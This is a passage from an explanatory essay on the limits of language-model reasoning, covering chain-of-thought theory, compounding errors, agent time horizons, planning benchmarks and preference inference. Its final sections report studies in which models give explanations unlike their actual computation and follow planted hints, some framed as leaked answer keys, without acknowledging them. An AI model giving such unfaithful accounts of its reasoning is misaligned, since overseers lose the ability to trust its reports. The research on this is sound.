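The model needs only the previous line and the next swap to write a new line. There are 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so each line takes a fixed amount of work, however long the list is. For 1,000 swaps the harness runs the model at least 1,000 times, so the number of steps that can depend on one another grows with the task. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero, because a result that took several layers to compute becomes part of the input to a fresh pass. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a transformer with one or two layers can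 then compose the swaps.

Li and colleagues prove a more general result. For any circuit with T gates, where T is at most some fixed power of the input's length, some transformer of fixed depth can simulate the circuit by writing roughly T intermediate tokens. Each token records the output of one gate. The network uses the token's position to determine which kind of gate comes next and where its two inputs are. The attention mechanism fetches those inputs from the text so far, and the rest of the layer computes the gate's output.

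This helps only if the model writes enough steps. If it reads 1,000 items but writes only ten intermediate tokens, each either 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible chains. A shallow circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one, so the ten tokens add little. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input, suitable transformers can keep track of anything with a fixed number of states, including the five parcels. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, they can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than such a power. With no limit on the steps, transformers can carry out any computation that a computer can, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*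 (2026).

Li and colleagues tested whether written steps help only by giving the network more to learn from. They trained some networks to output the correct partial results without letting them read those results back. Only the networks that could read their earlier steps composed the permutations well. The theory also fits an older experiment by other researchers, in which a model that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered directly. The dots gave the model extra passes but recorded no intermediate results.

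The TC⁰ limit doesn't apply to a model that writes out its working. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that a transformer reading its own output would fall outside their formal setup. TC⁰ is an upper bound on what a single pass can compute, and a loop of many passes can solve problems outside it.

The limit still applies when the whole answer must come from a single pass. If the shop's safety filter reads a conversation and returns "allow" or "block" in one pass, the assistant's ability to write out steps can't help the filter. The limit also applies to an assistant whose harness cuts it off after one token.

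The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Li and colleagues' successful networks learned from correct steps that the researchers had written. In testing, the researchers also supplied the correct earlier steps and measured how well the networks predicted the next ones. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), which uses swaps of five objects as one of its tasks, notes that standard training can have trouble with this task. Only some of the tokens in each example determine whether the answer is right, and they are mixed in with markers such as "swap" and full stops. So although composing 1,000 swaps is possible in theory, a particular assistant's ability to do it needs to be tested.

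### Errors that nobody repairs

Writing 1,000 lines also gives a model 1,000 chances to put a parcel on the wrong shelf. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, calls language models' reasoning primitive because the network spends the same amount of computation on every token. He acknowledges that a longer answer receives more computation, in proportion to its number of tokens, but argues that it is also more likely to go wrong.

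One of LeCun's slides, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes, gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Here e is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being correct. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent.

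The arithmetic is right, so the argument depends on its assumptions. The slide states that errors are independent, which LeCun calls "a very strong assumption" in the interview. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, adds the assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position and that errors cannot be corrected.

An average error rate per token can't simply go into the formula, because errors may not be independent and can cluster in some answers. If a tenth of a model's answers misread the question and have errors in 10 per cent of their tokens, while the rest are flawless, the average error rate is 0.01 per token, but 90 per cent of 1,000-token answers are entirely correct. However, if every answer that has been right so far has a 0.01 chance of going wrong at the next token, and no error can be repaired, the formula holds whether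 or not later errors depend on earlier ones. It then relies mainly on the assumption that errors can't be repaired.

A model can't delete a token it has written, but it can write "That's wrong, the order should be BCADE" and continue from the corrected line. The harness can also throw away a faulty line and run the model again. Miranda gives the example of a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, so that the system can go back when a step is invalid. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still describes an early error as something the model itself cannot roll back.

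Suppose that an answer that is on track goes off track with probability 0.01 at each step, and that one that is off track returns with probability 0.3 (an invented figure). Let w be the long-run share of steps at which it is off track. In the long run, departures and returns must balance:

0.01 × (1 − w) = 0.3 × w

This gives w = 0.01/0.31, or about 3 per cent. The system goes off track nearly ten times in 1,000 steps, but each lapse lasts a little over three steps on average. At the last step it has about a 97 per cent chance of being on track, although the chance that it never made an error is still 0.00004.

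The task determines which of these two figures matters. If the shop only wants to know where the parcels are at the end, an error in line 40 that is later corrected does no harm. If the assistant is writing a payment instruction that another program executes line by line, a correction may come too late. Some answers can also tolerate uncorrected errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as acceptable if it is close enough to a reference answer. Even on LeCun's assumptions, a 1,000-token answer that is allowed up to 15 wrong tokens has about a 95 per cent chance of being acceptable.

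The repair calculation also has a weakness, because it assumes that every error is equally likely to be repaired. Suppose instead that one error in a hundred is permanent, perhaps because the assistant has deleted a file or misunderstood the customer from the start. Permanent errors then occur at a rate of roughly 0.0001 per token, and the chance of avoiding them is about 90 per cent over 1,000 tokens and 37 per cent over 10,000. This is again exponential decay, but a hundred times slower. LeCun's formula can therefore have the right form even when the ordinary error rate is the wrong input.

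### What happens over many steps

How often errors matter and how often models repair them are questions for experiment. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens are easy to get right from the words around them, and that reliability depends on a small number of key tokens, such as facts and logical connectives. They write the probability of a correct answer as roughly

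(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much lower error rate of the others. If only ten tokens in 1,000 are key, with an error rate of 0.01, and the others are always right, the chance of a correct answer is 90 per cent.

The argument holds only if k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the length of the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9 per cent of tokens depended strongly on distant context. If that share held at every length, k would grow in proportion to n, and the chance of a correct answer would still fall exponentially. An answer of 10,000 tokens would contain 900 key tokens and, at the same error rate, have about a 0.01 per cent chance of being correct. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that k grows more slowly, but they haven't fitted the model to data, and they describe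 their account as a synthesis of other studies.

Dependence between errors can also make failure more likely than LeCun's formula implies. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models all the knowledge and the plan they needed for a long task, so they only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when their context already contained mistakes of their own, and making the models larger didn't remove this effect. Letting them think before answering reduced it and let them carry out much longer tasks in a single turn.

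*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula for errors that make later errors more likely. If the first step has an error rate of q, the rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where c measures how much earlier errors raise the risk. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.02, the error rate would be about 7 per cent by step 100. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and doesn't estimate q or c from data.

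Some measurements partly support LeCun's argument. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 runs of AI agents on tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant proportional loss with each extra step fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed. The kind of task affected the rate of decay almost as much as the model did. But a constant rate of loss doesn't show that errors are irreversible, because the agent may have repaired most of them and failed only because of the rest.

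Models also don't repair every error they can recognise. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) discusses earlier findings that models reliably fix an error when told that it came from someone else, yet leave the same error in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3 per cent. If one added word can change the chance of repair so much, an evaluator can't work out that chance from knowing that the model writes one token at a time.

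### Half-lives and time horizons

Failures per task matter more than failures per token to someone deciding what to delegate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task an agent can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that this horizon had been doubling about every 207 days. The 80 per cent horizon had been doubling at nearly the same rate, but was four to six times shorter.

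Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t would then be

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with an even chance of completing one day's work would have a 25 per cent chance of completing two. The 80 per cent horizon would be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50 per cent one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that early set, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

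This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, but the failure rate is measured on a whole agent, after any corrections it makes. If each token had a 0.01 chance of introducing a fatal error, an agent would have an even chance of failing within 69 tokens. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens on a task and succeeds half the time has a fatal error rate of only about 0.00007 per token.

Ord took the constant rate as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant rate would imply. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half. At a constant rate, that would fall to about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 per cent. This may be because people are better at correcting themselves, but Ord pointed out that combining results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

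The same difficulty affects the agents' curves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all tasks carry a 50 per cent risk of failure per hour and the other half a 10 per cent risk. An agent will succeed on 70 per cent of one-hour tasks and 53 per cent of two-hour tasks. The risk is constant within every task, but it appears to fall from 30 per cent in the first hour to 24 per cent in the second because the agent tends to fail the riskier tasks early.

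Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. Other researchers had fitted curves that seemed to show this. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that such curves are also compatible with failure rates that stay constant or even rise within each task, as long as tasks differ enough in difficulty.

Running the same task twice provides some of the missing information. In the invented example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 53 per cent, the same as the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. Zhao proves that the two figures match if the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task. If the risk rises during a task, two short runs both succeed more often than one run of twice the length. If it falls, they both succeed less often.

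Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's records. No model's results gave clear evidence of a falling risk, and the results for five leading models in the earlier of two data releases suggested a rising risk. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes that separate runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and researchers can't confirm either assumption from the data. A rising risk might reflect a real change during the task, or only that human time is a rough guide to how hard a task is for an agent. To tell which, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths.

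METR's horizons have other limits. The tasks were mostly in software and related fields, a program could score all of them, and the agents didn't have to work with other agents. METR says it had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at success rates such as 95 per cent. Ord's formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 seconds at 99 per cent reliability, but this extrapolation relies on the disputed assumption of a constant failure rate. Newer models have much longer horizons, and the rate at which they repair mistakes may be changing too. In the failed runs METR compared, an older GPT-4 agent tended to repeat actions that didn't work, while newer agents adapted to their mistakes far more often.

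### Running on without writing

LeCun's remedy is for a system to work out its answer in an internal representation before putting it into words. Some experimental language models already take extra internal steps, though by a simpler method than he proposes. They feed the network's internal state, a long list of numbers, back into the network several times before writing the next token. This lets them take more steps in sequence without writing more text, but no reader can check those internal states the way anyone can check a written line such as BCADE.

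Hong (2026) proves in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that accurate next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that such a system stays accurate when it runs on from its own internal states. For example, an internal state could have two parts. The first contains everything that matters for the next token, and the system reads it perfectly. The second has no effect on the next token and changes by a random amount at every step. During ordinary prediction, the system gets a fresh internal state from the real text each time, so the second part causes no trouble. When the system runs on from its own states, it can't know the random changes, so its error in the second part grows. If the average squared error is 1 after one step, it is 8 after eight steps and 16 after sixteen, while the next-token score stays perfect.

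Internal errors don't always keep growing. In another of Hong's examples, each step shrinks the existing error to 0.9 times its size before adding a new one. The average squared error is then 4.29 after eight steps and 5.08 after sixteen, and it never exceeds about 5.26. Shrinkage limits the accumulated error here, as the chance of repair did for written errors. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to train a network to reduce its internal errors. The researchers randomly corrupt parts of the internal state at some steps, so the network has to learn to detect and correct the damage.

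Hong's theorem shows that a next-token score can't guarantee how a system will behave when it keeps running internally, because two systems with the same score can then behave very differently. Anyone who wants to rely on eight internal steps therefore has to measure the error after eight. The theorem doesn't show that existing systems drift, or that drift would spoil their answers. In the first example, the drifting part affects the words only if a later step uses it. Doing well at the internal task doesn't guarantee good word prediction either. A network whose internal state never changes can predict that state perfectly, but it can do no better on the next token than guess from how common each token is overall.

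## What tests of planning show, and what they cannot show

Completing a long task requires avoiding or repairing mistakes and also working out which steps to take. Computer scientists call working out the steps planning, and they had precise tests for it long before language models existed. A planning task consists of a start state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a state where the goal holds.

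### A task with three blocks

The best-known example is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table. The arm can hold one block at a time and lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem in which a red block starts on top of a blue one, with a yellow block beside them. The goal is to have the blue block on the red one.

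| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| Unstack red from blue | The arm holds red; blue and yellow are on the table |
| Put red down | All three blocks are on the table |
| Pick up blue | The arm holds blue; red and yellow are on the table |
| Stack blue on red | Blue is on red; yellow is on the table |

A short program can check this plan by simulating it. At each step, the program confirms that the preconditions hold and then applies the effects. At the end, it checks that the goal has been met. A plan that began by picking up the blue block would fail at the first step, because the red block is on top of it. The program doesn't need a reference answer, so any valid plan passes.

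Finding a plan can be much harder than checking one. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 arrangements, and ten blocks in nearly 59 million. Programs called classical planners search through the possibilities, using rules of thumb to decide which to try first.

These tests leave out much of what people mean by planning. In them, the planner knows every relevant fact at the start and its actions never fail, while a firm planning a week's deliveries has neither advantage.

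### "LLMs can't plan"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) claim in their paper's title that large language models can't plan. Part of the evidence came from GPT-4, then the best model they had tested. On average, only about 12 per cent of its plans could be carried out and reached the goal. Training models further on planning problems made little difference.

Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, solved 356 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld tasks without a worked example, but none of the 600 renamed versions, in which the actions and objects had unrelated names. The renaming would not affect a classical planner, which uses only the preconditions and effects of each action.

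In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) explains the purpose of the test with an interview question, "Why are manhole covers round?" A good answer might once have shown that a candidate could reason, but now it probably shows that the candidate has practised on old interview questions. A language model may likewise have read many Blocksworld plans. Renaming makes remembered plans harder to use, so Kambhampati took GPT-4's sharp drop in performance as a sign that it was reconstructing familiar text, which he calls approximate retrieval.

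Besides presenting evidence about particular models, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that no system that takes constant time to produce each token can do principled reasoning on its own. That claim covers even systems nobody had yet built. It has the same gap as the argument about a single forward pass, since a model can write out intermediate steps. They anticipated this objection and replied that asking for written steps changes the original prompt or training. That may be true, but it leaves open what a model can do with the changed prompt or training. Their better reply was the experimental finding that written steps had been largely ineffective in the models they tested.

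### Pairing a model with a checker

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can still be useful for planning. They proposed a system called LLM-Modulo, in which a model suggests a plan and external programs check it. If a checker finds an error, the system reports it to the model, which tries again. If the checking is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid plan, every plan the system outputs is valid, however unreliable the model is. But the system will find a plan only if the model eventually suggests a valid one.

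The checker has to be separate from the model. On graph-colouring problems, in which connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own answers than when it gave its first answer. It often rejected a correct colouring and replaced it with a wrong one. Kambhampati warns that a person can also act as the checker without realising it. Someone who knows the right plan and keeps prompting until the model produces it has supplied part of the answer.

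In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of the o1 reasoning model. It solved 97.8 per cent of 600 ordinary Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, 52.8 per cent on the renamed version, and 37.3 per cent with completely random names. It did far better than earlier models on these tasks, but solved only about 24 per cent of 110 larger tasks, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Of 100 tasks with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

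Adding a sound checker raised the score on the 110 larger tasks from 24 to 98.2 per cent within seven rounds. Some improvement was inevitable, because a system that can try again will sometimes succeed by luck. If every attempt had an independent 24 per cent chance of success, seven attempts would solve about 85 per cent of the tasks, or fewer if some tasks were harder than others. So the model probably used the checker's feedback, as Valmeekam and colleagues suggest. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the checker raised the score from 12.7 to 43.6 per cent. The same calculation would give 61 per cent, so the model may have had almost no chance of solving many of those puzzles.

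GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, also did well in one of these loops, scoring 97 per cent in up to 50 rounds at a total cost of $2.48. OpenAI's o1-mini, working alone, scored 94 per cent on the same test for $2.70. The test was the calendar-scheduling part of the Natural Plan benchmark, which asks for meeting times that fit people's diaries. Valmeekam and colleagues class this as scheduling, which is mainly about allocating resources and is generally easier than planning. GPT-4o-mini alone solved fewer than 9 per cent of the small Blocksworld tasks. The 97 per cent therefore measures how the model and checker together did on a scheduling test, and it doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini can plan.

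### Language models against classical planners

The results for leading models soon changed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp released *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* in November 2025 and later added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to the study. They used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, Sokoban, lift control and making sandwiches for children with allergies. They generated 45 new tasks in each domain to reduce the chance that models had seen the answers.

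Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. Two of them, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, had won sections of the 2023 competition, and LAMA was a standard comparison in earlier studies. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
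| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking depends on the choice of domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks, while the best classical planner solved 31. On the tasks of coordinating planetary rovers, it solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. A firm whose problems resemble the rover tasks would learn little from the totals.

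The tasks were much larger than those in earlier studies. Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some tasks in the set had plans of over 1,000 steps, though the models did not necessarily solve the largest ones. The longest valid plan from a language model was GPT-5's 1,729-step solution to a lift-control task. On LeCun's assumptions, even a 1 per cent chance of error at each step would make a valid plan of that length almost impossible.

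A long plan isn't always hard to find. In Blocksworld, one can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block and hardly any search. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning often followed this strategy. The method is good, but a score on large Blocksworld tasks is weaker evidence about search than the number of blocks might suggest.

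Classical planners often solve a task within seconds on a single CPU core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but they acknowledge that classical planners are still much better at the harder task of finding the shortest one.

### What renaming can separate

The leading models' results with random names count heavily against the idea that they only recall plans with familiar words. But a model can also recognise a problem from its structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains despite the random names, but never the remaining four. If recognition explained its success, random names should have hurt it most in those four, yet it solved seven fewer tasks in each group. In the four unrecognised domains it still solved 134 of 180 tasks, compared with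 129 for Scorpion Maidu and 142 for DecStar.

Names still matter to some models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) separated the effect of names from structural difficulty, which they defined as the length of the shortest plan. They took 40 small Blocksworld tasks and replaced none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the names with meaningless ones. Every version of a task had the same shortest plan, so structural difficulty couldn't explain any change in the results.

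The model in this experiment, Qwen 2.5-72B, solved 27 of the 40 tasks with ordinary names and 16 with every name replaced. With the names replaced, it still attempted a plan every time, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible. With only 40 tasks, the size of the drop is uncertain. The study opens with the general statement that large language models perform poorly at classical planning, but it tested plans only from Qwen 2.5-72B. Its results don't contradict the much better scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

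Debnath and colleagues also found that an old formula from classical planning could rank tasks by structural difficulty without solving them. The formula assumes that an action never undoes anything useful. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the formula gives a task the same score whatever words describe it, so it can't predict how much a model's performance will drop when the names change.

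A drop in performance after renaming doesn't prove that a system relied on retrieval. Most people would also find rules about "zorbing a quib" harder to follow than rules about stacking a block, but they would still be reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning on the renamed tasks, which is consistent with meaningless names making the work harder. Renaming measures how much a system's performance depends on names, but researchers need other evidence to establish why.

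Another useful test is to change the rules slightly. In the three-block example, Huang, Mohan and colleagues add the sentence "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." The plan then needs six steps instead of four. If no stack may be more than one block high, there is no plan. Adding one-sentence constraints like these roughly halved performance across four reasoning models. Those models date from 2025 at the latest, so newer ones may do better, but a high score on standard Blocksworld may not carry over to a version with one extra rule.

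A single score can also hide different abilities. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning. Some were about whether an action was possible now or what it would change. Others were about whether a situation was reachable, or what must happen in every successful plan. For example, every successful plan for the red and blue blocks must include taking red off blue.

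In the statistical model that best balanced fit and simplicity, the chance of a correct answer was the product of two chances, one for each of two abilities. If these chances are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of a correct answer is 0.27, and perfecting the stronger ability raises it only to 0.3. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to judge individual actions, but did little to improve the ability to judge what was reachable or unavoidable. It is unknown whether the same split exists in the largest models.

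The study also found that a probe reading the models' internal activity classified proposed answers as valid or invalid with 66 per cent accuracy, while the models' own judgements were right 50 per cent of the time. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a model lacked the relevant information, though the model may not have been able to use it.

### Which claims survive

The 2024 claims are easier to assess separately, because some described particular models and others described every system of a certain kind.

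| Claim | What it covers | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans work | One model | Still true of that model in those tests |
| Renaming reduces success almost to zero | The models tested by early 2024 | Doesn't extend to GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Language models can't plan by themselves | A class of systems | False for these benchmarks if the class includes reasoning models |
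| A fixed amount of time per token rules out principled reasoning | A class of systems | At most a limit on answers without written steps |
| A model alone can't guarantee a valid plan | A class of systems | Survives |
| A sound checker lets only valid plans through | Any model paired with such a checker | Survives |

Whether the general claim is true depends on which systems count as language models. Valmeekam and colleagues put o1 in a new category, "large reasoning models", because its developers had trained it differently. If Gemini 3.1 Pro belongs in that category too, its success doesn't refute a claim about ordinary language models, but that claim also can't be used to argue that Gemini 3.1 Pro can't plan.

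Someone could also accept that these systems produce valid plans but deny that they are really planning. Kambhampati drew a similar distinction between principled reasoning and finding approximate shortcuts. Valid plans for new tasks with random names make simple lookup implausible, but they don't show what procedure the model followed. Experiments on the model's internal activity, like those on latent planning in rhymes, test that procedure more directly.

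The two surviving claims about guarantees don't depend on how good models become. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues needed a checker to find out which. But a checker's guarantee covers only the rules someone has written down. If a delivery firm's checker leaves out a bridge's weight limit, it may approve a plan that sends a lorry over the bridge.

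### From a plan to a goal

All of these tests include the goal in the task, so a valid plan is evidence that a system can work towards a goal it has been given, but not that it has goals of its own. People who watch a system act effectively often conclude that it wants whatever it tends to bring about. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows mathematically that behaviour alone can't justify this conclusion.

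They describe an agent with two functions. A reward function R gives each action in each state a number, which is higher the more the agent favours that action. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule that specifies what the agent does in every state:

p(R) = π

"Planner" has a broader meaning here than in the competition. It covers anything that connects preferences to behaviour, including bad habits and systematic mistakes. An observer can see what the agent does, but has to infer both p and R.

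A robot that can turn left or right at each junction might always turn left. At least three combinations of planner and reward produce this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses the action with the lower reward | 0 | 1 |
| Turns left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

A robot that always turns left may like turning left and be good at getting what it likes. It may instead like turning right and reliably do the opposite, or it may follow a fixed rule and have no preference. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every policy is ambiguous in this way, because for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

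Further observation helps with a different kind of ambiguity. If the robot turns left and its charger is on the left, it may want to reach the charger or just to turn left. An experimenter can move the charger to the right and see which way the robot turns. If we assume that the robot pursues its goal competently, the result will favour one explanation. Without that assumption, whatever the robot does next will again fit a good planner, a perverse one or a fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so no additional behavioural test could distinguish between these explanations.

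We cannot identify an agent's preferences just by choosing the simplest explanation of its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function together. A program that describes the agent's policy needs only a few more lines to specify that the agent has no preferences. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds little length, because the program only has to put a minus sign in front of each. An account on which someone wants to be healthy but sometimes gives in to temptation is therefore about as simple as one on which she wants to be ill but is very bad at making herself ill.

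They argue that a realistic account of a person's wants and biases would take a longer program than these strange alternatives, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. This claim is a conjecture, and the results on simplicity also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. The basic result that any reward function fits any policy doesn't depend on either assumption.

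If the aim is only to predict behaviour, the ambiguity may not matter. The online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories always make the same predictions, people can use either one. But someone who wants to help the robot needs to know whether to clear the road on the left or steer it to the right. The explanations also predict different behaviour if an engineer replaces the robot's planner with one that always chooses the higher reward. A robot with a higher reward for turning left will keep turning left, while one with a higher reward for turning right will start turning right.

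### Narrowing the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann allow that we can infer people's preferences from their behaviour if we make further assumptions. People constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. One is that people usually do what they want, apart from occasional mistakes. Dennett's intentional stance, under which we treat a chess computer as trying to win, relies on a similar assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. With enough of them, we can use data to narrow down what someone might want, but a false one can make us confident in a wrong answer. For example, if we assume that people make only random errors, we will mistake a regular bad habit for a preference.

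Evidence about internals can also help, because it goes beyond the policy. An engineer who opens up the robot may find a single line of code that always outputs "left", which would support the fixed rule. Or she may find a number for each direction and a routine that compares them. If changing the numbers makes the robot turn right, then the numbers help determine its choice, and a fixed rule is no longer a good explanation.

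She still has to decide what the numbers mean. A routine that picks the lower number could be minimising something the robot likes or, just as well, a cost, as route-finding software does. Deciding whether a high voltage stands for 1 or 0 is the same problem. She could look at how training changes the numbers and what else in the robot uses them. If the number for a direction rises whenever the robot hits a wall there, "cost" is a better name for it than "liking".

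Some uncertainty about a real system is easier to reduce. Suppose a shop's AI assistant often offers vouchers to customers who complain. It may be trying to keep them happy, trying to end conversations quickly, or following a sentence in its instructions. The shop can delete the sentence and see whether the offers continue, or test cases in which offering a voucher would prolong the conversation. These tests can show what the offers depend on, which may be enough to predict the shop's voucher bill. To conclude that the assistant wants happy customers, the shop would also need an assumption about how the assistant's wants lead to its actions, or evidence from inside the model that supports such an assumption.

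## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A shop that wants to know why its assistant offers vouchers might read what the assistant wrote before making the offer. Many current models produce a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer and that the model can use as input while generating the rest. An evaluator who reads only this text is describing the system by the tokens it emits. People draw three conclusions from such a description: that the written steps help produce the answer, that they describe how the system produced it, and that their limits are the system's limits.

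Any one of these can be true without the others. A clerk who adds a long column of figures on paper needs the paper to get the total. Another might add it in her head and then write out working because the form has a box for it. Her working played no part in getting the total and may not match what she did. Running out of space on the form doesn't show that a clerk can't add.

### A sum and its explanation

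The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that produced the rabbit couplet also looked at how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic found two parallel paths, one that estimates the total and one that works out its last digit exactly. Together, these can determine the answer. For example, if the estimate is 92 and is off by at most four, the total lies between 88 and 96, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

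When asked how it got 95, the model describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to calculate them internally without that guidance.

The model gave this explanation after the answer, so the example doesn't show that working written before an answer is wrong. If the model had written out the carrying first, it could have used the written digits. As with the couplets, the research method captures only part of what the model computes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which describes these experiments in detail, reports that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The experiment is good evidence that the parallel paths exist, but it can't rule out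 something like carrying elsewhere in the network. The model's explanation is still a poor guide to how it reached the answer, because it doesn't mention the estimate.

Anthropic found that the reasoning a model writes before its answer can be accurate or inaccurate. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was finding the square root of 64, and its internal activity represented that step. When the problem needed the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no sign of it. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead to that answer.

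### Planting a hint

Tracing a model's internal activity takes a few hours of human work even for a short prompt. A quicker test is to add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer and see whether its reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

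Young tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. For each question he picked a wrong answer at random as the target. One hint stated that a Stanford professor believed the target was correct, and another stated that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A third put the target in a tag marked as the answer key, a fourth stated that an automated grader expected it, and a fifth claimed that someone had got it from the key without authorisation. The sixth moved the target to position A. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each hint in turn. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the target, which happened 10,276 times.

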